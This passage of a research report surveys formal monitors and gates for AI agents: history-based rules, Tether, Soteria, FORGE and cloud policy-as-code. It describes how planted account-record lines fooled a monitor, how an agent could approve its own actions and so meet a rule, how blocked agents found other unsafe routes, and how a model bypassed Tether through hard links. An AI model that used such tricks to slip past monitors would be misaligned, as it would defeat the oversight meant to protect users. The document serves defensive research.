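History was more useful where the recordings included it. In two banking runs, for example, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an attacker's email. Both runs use the same tools in the same order, but a rule that permits transfers only to already known accounts allows the first transfer and blocks the second.

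In GPT-4o's banking runs, this refinement reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 honest runs. Across 700 honest banking runs from many models, the refinement removed 75 false alarms, so the improvement is not due to the small sample.

A rule that relies on history also gives attackers a new target. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like an entry from the account records, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. They then tightened the rule to accept an account number only if it came in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines stopped working, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup could still get past the monitor.

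The value of formal monitoring depends on what the trace records and who can write to it. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data and an identifier for any approval. The harness has this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it adds little overhead. For the refund rule, the shop needs to record at least the order, the amount and who approved the refund.

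### Combining several kinds of evidence

Even a complete history may not be enough if the monitor examines only one aspect of it. The multi-aspect study by Kekatos and colleagues describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible on its own, but the free-text part of the amended list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not fly under the marking. To refuse the crossing, a monitor must track the aircraft's location, keep a record that it still has the marking and read the text in the cargo list.

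The researchers built separate monitors for place, time and text, and combined their verdicts. They tested the monitors on nine attacks and nine legitimate runs in a simulation of medical evacuation.

| Monitors in use | Successful attacks out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 |
| Place and time | 5 |
| Time and text | 4 |
| Place and text | 3 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 |
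| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0 |

None of these combinations blocked a legitimate run. A simpler check that judged each call without any history let six attacks through and refused three of the nine legitimate runs. A second simulation, about military supplies, gave identical results, but its attacks were deliberate copies of the first nine, so it adds little independent evidence.

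The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules. Random variations on the same scenarios, 400 in each simulation, also produced no misses and no false alarms, but they came from the same seven families of attack. The text monitor is just a list of words, so an attacker could avoid it by paraphrasing. The comparison is more informative than the final score because it shows how a monitor can work exactly as designed and still miss most attacks of this kind.

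Unlike the replay study, this one also examined what happens after a refusal. A simple planning program with no information about the rules ran 400 simulated missions. It broke a rule in 77% of missions without the monitors and in none with them. After a refusal, it tried another destination or sought the missing permission, and 85% of the missions still succeeded. The rest had no permissible route.

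The tests also exposed a mistake in the set-up. The agent had access to the tool that grants permissions, so it could authorise its own actions and satisfy the rule. The researchers corrected this by recording who issued each permission and accepting none from the agent.

### Poor rules and false alarms

A monitor applies whatever rule it has, including a bad one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete rules.

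Runtime monitoring can produce mostly false alarms, as Legunsen and colleagues found. They monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects against 199 existing rules for the correct use of Java's standard library, 182 written by hand and 17 inferred by software from recorded runs. Investigating a portion of the reported violations and reporting the bugs took about 1,200 hours. Of 652 violations of the handwritten rules, 82.81% were false alarms, as were 97.89% of 200 violations of the inferred rules. Only 11 of the handwritten rules helped find any bugs.

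The monitors had correctly detected that the programs broke the rules, but breaking a rule often did no harm. The handwritten rules came from sentences in Java's documentation about what a programmer "must" or "should" do, or what it "is better to" do, and a program can ignore some of that advice and still work.

Discarding the obviously defective rules did not solve the problem. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 larger projects after removing 21 broken rules. They examined all 742 violations and found that 85.95% were false alarms. Even among the 11 rules that found a bug this time, the false-alarm rate was 41.8%.

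Supporters of monitoring can point out that the original study also led to 95 bug reports, and that developers had fixed 74 of the bugs by publication. More importantly, the refund rule differs from general advice about Java. The shop has decided that nobody may receive more than 200 dollars without approval, so a larger payment without it is a real violation even if the customer deserved the money. A false alarm would require an error in the record, such as a missing approval. This defence works for rules that state exactly what an organisation forbids, but much less well for broad rules such as the five in the replay study, which stand in for a harm that nobody has defined precisely.

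Incomplete rules are a harder problem for monitoring. A monitor that covers only refunds will miss a 2,000-dollar store credit, just as a scanner would. The advantage of monitoring is that once someone notices the omission, the shop can apply a new rule to old traces to find out how often the problem has already occurred, as long as those traces include credits.

Automatic translation of policies into formal rules is not yet reliable. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A person who knows the shop's policy should therefore check the rule before it starts blocking customers.

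### Delay and cost

Checking a rule takes very little time compared with running a model. Wang and colleagues measured 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions on their code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds. The three combined monitors in the evacuation simulation took about 0.005 milliseconds per event. Systems that do more work around each action are slower but still fast. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a prototype that checks each proposed change to cloud infrastructure and keeps a tamper-evident record. The paper cites a median of 53 milliseconds for another system, which signs its records.

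Monitoring can slow ordinary programs much more. It made the Java tests take up to 4.3 times as long on average in the first study and 7.4 times in the second. Those programs can produce huge numbers of method calls, and JavaMOP was checking many rules at once. An agent usually makes far fewer tool calls and waits for the model before each one.

The larger expenses and delays come from responding to violations. If a rule sends the problem back to the model, the shop pays for another model call. Progent also needs model calls to write and revise its lists. If a rule refers the problem to a person, the customer waits for an answer, which could take hours. In the 400 simulated missions, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

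Refusals can also leave the job undone. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agent found other unsafe routes. They call this the verifier tax and caution that the finding rests on one study. A low number of improper refunds would not be enough if customers with valid claims also went unpaid, so the shop should measure both.

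## The case for proving the rule in advance and enforcing it at runtime

Supporters of the third position propose that the shop put a gate between the agent and the payment provider. The gate is a small program that checks each refund the model requests at runtime and either passes it on or blocks it. Before deployment, engineers prove that the gate applies the refund rule correctly. They don't have to analyse the rest of the agent, which can save a lot of work, since OpenClaw has more than 16,000 files and the refund check is two lines long.

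Theory also supports this division of labour. No tool can decide for every program whether it obeys certain rules, but a gate can easily enforce some of those rules at runtime. The same theory shows which rules a gate cannot enforce.

### What a gate can enforce

Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The monitor must decide whether to halt using only the events so far, so it cannot act on a violation that doesn't show up in any finite part of the run.

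A monitor that works by halting the agent cannot enforce the rule that every approved refund must eventually be paid, or that every customer must eventually get a reply. No single event marks a violation of these rules, and halting the agent would stop it from paying or replying. Computer scientists use the term "liveness properties" for rules that require something good to happen eventually.

A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce every safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give the example of a rule that a program must do something before it stops. If a shop required its agent to send a confirmation before any session ended, such a monitor would break the rule by ending a session before the confirmation was sent. A gate that can refuse one call and let the session continue could block the call and still let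 the agent send the confirmation.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin, Vincent Jugé, Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu, also distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. For instance, a monitor can observe time passing but can't prevent it. The shop's gate can therefore enforce "no refunds more than 30 days after purchase" by refusing late refunds, but it can't enforce "pay every approved refund within 30 days" by refusing actions, because that rule is broken when the thirtieth day ends without payment.

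The distinction also affects when a gate has to act. Hamlen and his co-authors describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back, so any check has to come before the loan. The shop would be in the same position if the harness gave a shell process the payment provider's key. The gate might record what the process did next but could not prevent it, so it would have to act before the harness handed over the key.

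### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues worked out which rules three kinds of mechanism can enforce on arbitrary programs. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Execution monitoring runs alongside the program and intervenes before it breaks a rule. Program rewriting changes the program in advance so that it cannot break the rule, for example by inserting checks.

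In their mathematical model, a program uses three tapes. The work tape is its memory, and the trace tape records the events an enforcement mechanism can observe. The input tape holds information the mechanism cannot have before the run, such as what users will type and how random choices will turn out. A program complies with a rule about individual runs only if it obeys the rule for every possible input tape.

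The paper dates from 2006 and does not discuss language models, so putting a model's outputs on the input tape is a new application of its framework. The outputs fit the definition well because the harness's code exists before the run and the outputs arrive during it.

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. A property is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right yes-or-no answer for every program. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the analyser can try every combination of them.

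Earlier researchers had held that monitors could enforce a larger class of rules, the co-recursively enumerable properties. A property belongs to this class if some procedure rejects every violating program in finite time, though it may run forever on a compliant one. Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class is too large because it includes rules that forbid every intervention the monitor could make, and rules whose violations a monitor would detect too late to prevent.

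Rewriting can enforce a rule P if a computable function R turns any program M into a new program R(M) such that:

P(R(M)) holds for every M

P(M) ⟹ M ≈ R(M)

The first condition requires the new program to comply in every case. The second requires a program that already complied to still behave equivalently (≈).

Every decidable rule is also co-recursively enumerable, but not the other way round. Rewriting can enforce every decidable rule except the useless one that no program satisfies. The class of rules that rewriting can enforce overlaps with the class of co-recursively enumerable rules, but neither contains the other. The rules that a monitor can actually enforce are those in both classes.

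| Rule for an arbitrary program | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It stops on at least one input | No | No | No |

The secret-file rule compares what the program does with what it would have done without the file, and a monitor observes only one of those runs. A rewriter can enforce the rule by removing the file's name from every directory listing the program receives. These results assume that two programs are equivalent if they behave alike, which no algorithm can decide in general. If one could, rewriting would add nothing to static analysis for rules about individual runs.

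Monitoring can enforce more rules than static analysis, but Hamlen and colleagues do not conclude that it is always better, because a monitor usually slows the program down and may have to undo a half-finished job. The comparison also assumes both mechanisms have the same information. If an analyser reads source code and a monitor has only the compiled program, each may be able to enforce rules the other can't.

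### Why a gate is easier to check than an agent

Suppose the shop's agent runs another company's plug-in before each refund, and nobody has written the approval check:

```
def handle_refund(order_id, amount):
    run_plugin(order_id)
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

When the plug-in makes no payments itself, the function breaks the refund rule only if the plug-in finishes. If the plug-in loops forever on every order, the agent never pays anyone and so complies. An analyser that was right about every such agent would have to determine whether an arbitrary plug-in ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general.

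The programmer can avoid the problem, without finding out whether the original version broke the rule, by inserting the shop's usual approval check between the plug-in and the payment. If the plug-in loops forever, the agent pays nothing, and if it finishes, the check runs before the payment. This is a small case of program rewriting, and it meets both conditions. The new agent complies whatever the plug-in does, provided that no other route leads to the payment provider, and an agent that always had approval behaves as it did before.

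Code inspection is still useful, but undecidability forces designers of analysers to choose between false alarms and misses. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of an analyser that enforces "the program eventually stops" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it raises a false alarm about every program that takes longer to stop. An analyser built to favour false alarms over misses would reject the plug-in version of handle_refund that lacks the check, and few shops would object.

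### Proving a rule for runs of any length

The refund check applies to one payment at a time. When a rule depends on history, it is harder to tell whether a sequence of permitted actions could get around it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Tether* for agents that run shell commands. In their example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not upload the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. A gate that checked only the command's text would treat both uploads alike.

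Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds back any network requests. Tether translates what it recorded into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

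Each file has a confidentiality label, which in rising order is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. Copying the inventory over the report changes the report's label to Sensitive, so the policy refuses the second upload. Tether also keeps a label T for the agent's context, the information that the model has received. When the agent reads a file r with label σ(r), the context takes the higher of the two labels:

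T′ = max(T, σ(r))

The policy is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove, among other things, that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. The core of the argument is an induction on the number of actions:

1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive.
2. Suppose that T is still at most Sensitive after n actions. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise it, and the policy allows these only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. The higher of two such labels is also at most Sensitive.
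3. T is therefore at most Sensitive after n + 1 actions, and so after any number of them.

The full proof must also show that labels follow data through copies, so the agent cannot get at a Secret file by giving it another name. Like the argument about "every a" in handle_refund, the result covers anything the model might output, but it also covers sequences of any length. The researchers proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. They used a language model to write the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it.

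They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each action. They tested auto mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Honest runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
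|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could record and model every action. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it repeatedly on benchmark runs, so a new user might see more false alarms. But 50 of the 74 false alarms were for unrequested edits to protected files, which many companies would want to stop. Another 17 arose when the agent read files marked Sensitive or Secret, often through a broad search that opened every file on the machine.

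### Checking the plan as well as the action

A gate can block an action without giving the agent an alternative. This can lead to the verifier tax, where an agent commits few violations but also finishes few tasks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan and checking it before the agent calls any tool.

The plan is a graph of steps, with conditions on the arrows between them. For a refund, the agent might look up the order and go straight to the payment step if the amount is at most 200 dollars. Otherwise it would ask a member of staff and go to the payment step only after an approval. The verifier works out what must be true whenever the agent reaches each step. Writing Σ(PAY) for what it knows at the payment step:

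Σ(PAY) = (a ≤ 200) ∨ approved(o, a)

This satisfies the refund rule, so the plan passes. If the model had left out the approval step, the verifier would have no information about the amount at that point, so it would return the plan with an explanation of the failure. The model can retry up to eight times. The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that each call meets the tool's stated requirements.

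The agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the extended trace would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for the remaining steps.

Planning also helps with some rules that a blocking monitor cannot enforce. One set of test tasks requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. A monitor can't make the agent do that by refusing calls, but the verifier can reject any plan that could finish without reading the file. The monitor checks again at the end of the task for anything left undone, though neither check can force the model to carry out the step.

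He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and general computer work. Soteria had no violations, while the best alternative, including AgentSpec among those tested, avoided violations on 93% of tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation, and Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

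The researchers also tested Soteria on the airline tasks by adding its parts one at a time. Sub-plans are pre-checked procedures the model can reuse, such as a cancellation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Checked plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
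| Checked plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Checked plan with sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking the plan removed only a few violations, because the model can depart from a good plan and sometimes starts with one the verifier could not fully approve. The monitor removed the rest. The experiment did not test this monitor without a plan, so it does not show how much the plan adds to monitoring.

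Soteria's advantage in task success is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without any safeguard, counting tasks with violations, but only 18.6% with Soteria. Planning is also expensive in conversations, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria, compared with 32 cents without a safeguard.

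### Rules about where information came from

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what influenced it. An email to an outsider may be harmless if the agent wrote it from public documents, but not if a stranger's instructions led the agent to include a confidential file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate that enforces rules of this kind. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that might have influenced the action.

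Their rule for the email example looks like this, with slightly simplified names:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads along a chain of any length. The last line blocks an outgoing message that depends on both untrusted and sensitive information. The shop could use the same approach to refuse a large refund unless it depends on an approval from a member of staff, rather than a customer's claim to have approval.

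The rules are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog query on a finite set of facts always finishes and has exactly one answer, so FORGE can reach a verdict on every action even when it is impossible to determine whether the agent's code complies. Engineers can also check the rules for contradictions and redundancies before deployment, although these checks can miss some when the rules are recursive, like the ones above. FORGE offers a weaker guarantee than Tether because it blocks every action the policy denies but does not prove that the policy achieves a stated goal.

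Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark used to test Progent. The stricter one forbids any consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted text. The other checks whether the user requested the action and where details such as the recipient came from. In the runs below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

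| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Reminder and origin rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Reminder and stricter rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the origin rules also blocked about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and the stricter rules blocked more than half. The same gate enforced both policies, so the difference comes from the rules. A proof that a gate applies its policy correctly doesn't show how much useful work the policy will block.

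FORGE did better on customer-service tasks. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks, though one of the three models did slightly worse in each. The rules here came from the company policy the agent was supposed to follow, so an explained refusal could help it find the right answer, whereas in AgentDojo a refusal often blocked something the user wanted. The median check in the airline tests took less than a millisecond, so speed was not a problem.

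### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers the rule as someone wrote it. If the shop's programmer had typed 20000 instead of 200, Lean could give a valid proof that the gate enforces the wrong limit. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected rules they had encoded wrongly and added missing ones. Soteria's monitor and its scoring rely on the same formal rules, so "no violations" means the agent kept to those rules, and an omission in them would not show up in the score.

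All three groups answer this objection. Sistla and colleagues separate the detailed rules from the short statements that the rules must guarantee. A manager who could not follow 24 rules can still judge whether "Secret data never enters the agent's context" is what the company wants. If the rules do not guarantee that statement, the same tool can search for a sequence of actions that the rules allow but that violates it.

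Palumbo and colleagues accept that translating a written policy into Datalog carries no formal guarantee. They recommend checking that at least one rule covers each written requirement and that each rule has a basis in the text. They went through their own policies clause by clause, which took a few hours per domain, and the resulting rules apply to every later task in that domain. These precautions are sensible, especially because language models still make many mistakes in such translations. But the checks start from the written policy, so they would not reveal that the shop had forgotten to include store credit in it.

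A second objection is that the proof covers only the events that reach the gate, as the gate receives them. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. A mechanism may lack the computing power to reach the right verdict, in which case a better one might succeed, or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, and then any mechanism with the same view would also fail. FORGE's guarantee therefore holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. In the AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

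Tether's proofs start from abstract actions such as "copy", and nobody has proved that the translation from system calls to those actions is correct. To test it, Sistla and colleagues generated scripts that move data by many routes and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the system. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after repairs. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

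The researchers argue that every such bypass has a specific cause that engineers can fix permanently, whereas a language model acting as the monitor may fail again on a similar input. That is an advantage, but the attacks covered only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain. Soteria's plan checks have a similar weakness because they assume each tool behaves as its description states, though the system stops the run if a tool's result contradicts the description.

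Some harmful actions break no rule that can be stated precisely enough for a gate to enforce. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but any guarantee would then depend on the model classifying them correctly.

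False alarms matter more in daily use than in a benchmark because real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether's measured rates held, the gate would stop that attack along with about 47 legitimate runs. Sistla and colleagues propose tracking data more finely to reduce false alarms. They also suggest asking the user about unrequested edits and unfamiliar websites instead of refusing them.

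## Evidence from the cloud on whether scanned rules are in force

The second condition for enforcement is that the safeguard is active in the deployed version and set to block. Proof that a gate applies the refund rule correctly doesn't help if someone has switched the gate off. There is little direct evidence on how often agents fail this condition, but cloud engineers have worked on the same problem for years. They describe servers, networks and storage in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, for which Terraform is the most widely used tool. They scan those files for unsafe settings, then have to find out whether the running system matches the files.

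Suppose the shop keeps its customers' invoices in a storage bucket, a named container for files on a cloud provider's computers. The shop has a rule that no bucket may be public, because strangers could read the invoices in a public one.

### One rule at five stages

In Terraform, the shop's bucket on AWS might look like this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  bucket = "shop-invoices"
}

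resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "invoices" {
  bucket              = aws_s3_bucket.invoices.id
  block_public_policy = var.block_public
}
```

The first block creates the bucket. The second can make AWS reject any access policy that would open the bucket to the public. The example leaves out three related AWS settings. The value of the setting in the second block comes from a variable, so that the same files can be used for testing and production.

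The earliest check is a scan of the files when a programmer proposes a change. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025) used two scanners, Checkov and Tfsec, in *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform*. Both check the value of block_public_policy, and an automated pipeline can reject the change if the value is wrong. But a scanner reads only the files, so it may find that the variable is true by default and cannot detect that the production environment supplies false.

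The next opportunity comes when Terraform draws up its plan, a list of the changes it would make to the cloud. By then it has filled in the variables. A policy engine can read the plan before Terraform carries it out. Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, give an example in which Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine, searches a plan for servers that lack a required label. A similar rule for the bucket would be:

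```
deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block"
    r.change.after.block_public_policy == false
    msg := sprintf("%s permits public access", [r.address])
}
```

The rule checks the planned changes and produces a message for each one that would leave the setting false. It catches the production value that the scan missed. But it produces no message for a bucket with no public-access block, so the team needs a second rule for that case. The plan also doesn't cover a bucket that someone creates by hand on the provider's website.

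Admission is a check that some platforms make on requests to create or change something. The best-known example is Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. Its central server can pass each request to an admission controller, which accepts or rejects it before the change takes effect. The controller receives the final values and the requester's identity, whichever tool sent the request. It would check requests for the shop's bucket only if the shop created buckets through Kubernetes, which is possible with add-ons.

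An audit reads the settings of live resources from the provider, so it can find a public bucket no matter who made it public or how. By then the bucket has already been public, perhaps for minutes or a day, depending on how often the audit runs. Some audit tools can make the bucket private automatically, but they can't recover an invoice that a stranger has already downloaded.

Finally, the provider can prohibit public buckets. On AWS, an administrator can block public access for a whole account, which overrides the settings of individual buckets. This works because, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Terraform, the website and the command line all make their changes through the provider's programming interface. However, an administrator can lift the block unless another rule prevents that, and the block does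 not stop a web server with legitimate access to the bucket from giving the invoices to anyone who asks.

| Stage | What the check reads | Can it block? | A public bucket it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the change | Files in the repository | Yes, by refusing the change | One that a production variable makes public |
| Check of the plan | Changes Terraform is about to make | Yes, by stopping the deployment | One that someone creates by hand |
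| Admission | Each request to the platform | Yes, by rejecting the request | One created outside the platform |
| Audit | Settings of live resources | No, though it can trigger a repair | One that was public only between two audits |
| Provider-level prohibition | Requests to the provider and existing access settings | Yes | One in an account without the prohibition |

The later stages depend less on guesses about what will run, but mistakes are more disruptive to correct there. A programmer can fix a rejected file in a minute, whereas a rejected deployment may hold up a release, so it makes sense to use several stages. If the shop could have only one, the provider-level prohibition would be the best choice for this rule, because it applies to buckets the shop has forgotten about.

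### How a rule can be present without blocking anything

Four of the five stages can block, but whether they do depends on settings outside the rule. Foalem and colleagues describe engines that can return "allow", "warn" or "deny", and other software has to act on the result. The command in their OPA example prints any violations but, as written, still finishes successfully, so a pipeline that checked only whether the command succeeded would proceed with the deployment. The team has to add an option or a further step that turns a violation into a failure.

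Many policy tools let users choose whether a rule blocks violations or only reports them. Checkov has a "soft fail" option, which reports violations without failing the pipeline. Sentinel, a policy language from Terraform's maker HashiCorp, has three enforcement levels. An advisory rule only produces a warning, a person with the right permission can override a soft-mandatory rule, and nobody can override a hard-mandatory rule without changing the policy itself. Kubernetes' built-in admission policies can deny a request, return a warning to the person who made it, or add a note to the audit log. Gatekeeper, a controller that applies OPA rules in Kubernetes, offers "deny", "warn" and "dryrun". Azure and Google Cloud have equivalents for their own policies.

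Like the log-only setting in AWS's gateway for agents, these modes let a company try out a rule before enforcing it. A company with 400 buckets, for instance, needs a trial period to find out which of them serve images to its public website. As with the AWS setting, the danger is that nobody switches the rule to blocking afterwards. An inspector who opens the rule file sees the same condition whether the rule blocks or only reports. The difference may be one word in another file, or a setting in the provider's console that isn't in the repository.

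Exemptions have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A programmer can make Checkov ignore one rule for one resource by adding a comment that begins "checkov:skip". In Kubernetes, administrators divide a cluster of machines into areas called namespaces. Kubernetes has a built-in check on pods, the units in which applications run, and separate labels on each namespace set the levels at which the check blocks, warns and logs. A namespace without these labels gets the cluster's default, which restricts nothing unless an administrator has changed it. Administrators can also exempt particular users or whole namespaces.

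Scanners may not detect the missing labels. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger et al., 2026) tested ten scanners on deliberately faulty configuration files, and none reported a namespace without the labels. So a team could get a clean report on this point while the built-in check was blocking nothing.

Engineers must also decide what happens when the checker doesn't answer. Kubernetes has a setting for external admission controllers that can be Fail, which rejects any request that can't be checked, or Ignore, which lets the request through. Letting requests through, or "failing open", can be the better choice for some systems, because if the checker crashes and Kubernetes rejects every change, engineers may be unable to deploy the repair. Gatekeeper has shipped with Ignore as its default. A team that relies on Gatekeeper to enforce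 a rule about public data should either change that value or accept that the rule lapses during an outage, including one caused by an attacker.

Some rules have no effect unless a separate component enforces them. A Kubernetes network policy states which pods may communicate with each other, but Kubernetes relies on a network plug-in to enforce it, as Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside Job*. If the cluster's plug-in doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts and stores the policy, but traffic flows as before. The policies also don't apply to a container (an application packaged with the software it needs) that uses its host machine's network directly.

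Putting these settings together, an admission rule reliably blocks a forbidden request x only if:

loaded ∧ mode = deny ∧ x in scope ∧ x not exempt ∧ (checker answers ∨ failure setting = Fail)

An inspector can't learn any of these five terms from the rule's condition. The inspector can look up the mode, scope, exemptions and failure setting, provided someone thinks to ask for them and the answers come from the live system. Even if all five are correct, the rule acts only on new requests. A bucket that was public before the rule came into force stays public until someone changes it, which is a reason to run an audit as well as admission checks.

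### Policy files and scan results as evidence

Foalem and colleagues studied policy-as-code in open-source projects. They chose nine tools, including OPA, Gatekeeper and Cedar, and searched GitHub for files that matched each tool's pattern, such as the .rego extension for OPA rules. From 6,010 candidates, they kept 399 repositories that had some popularity and recent activity, which contained 12,152 policy files. They then classified a sample of 373 files with help from a language model. Of the sampled files, 65.4% were for security and 21.3% were for compliance with standards.

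Of the 399 repositories, 147 (37%) were documentation, tutorials or demonstrations, and 127 (32%) were toolkits for other developers. Only 68 (17%) were projects for running infrastructure, and 50 (12%) were applications. A policy file in a tutorial was probably never meant to block anything. The researchers counted files and classified their purposes, but they did not measure whether any engine loaded the files or whether a failed check could stop a deployment. The study therefore shows that developers write and share such rules, but not how many are in force.

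*On Prescription or Off Prescription* (Shamim, Hu and Rahman, 2025) examined 544 Kubernetes configuration files, 356 from an unnamed company and 188 from open-source projects. It compared them with 53 recommendations by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards. In the company's set, 18.0% of the files broke at least one recommendation, compared with 17.9% in the open-source set, even though the company used three of the five scanners in the study. The scanners may have missed the violations, or they may have reported them and nothing made the programmers act. Either way, the fact that the company had three scanners would have been poor evidence that its files were compliant.

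Unfamiliarity may partly explain this. In a survey of 20 practitioners, 16 of the 53 recommendations were unknown to at least one person, and some were unknown to as many as 40%. The survey is too small to give precise percentages, but a programmer who has never heard of a setting is unlikely to question a warning mode that someone else chose.

Verdet and colleagues examined Terraform files from 812 open-source projects: 401 for AWS, 137 for Azure and 274 for Google Cloud. They collected the projects between September 2022 and April 2023 and removed tutorials, coursework and deliberately insecure examples, which makes the sample closer to real use than the policy-file study's. They then ran two scanners, Checkov and Tfsec, with checks that matched recognised security standards. In the median AWS project, 71% of Checkov's checks passed and 49% of Tfsec's, because the tools covered different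 recommendations.

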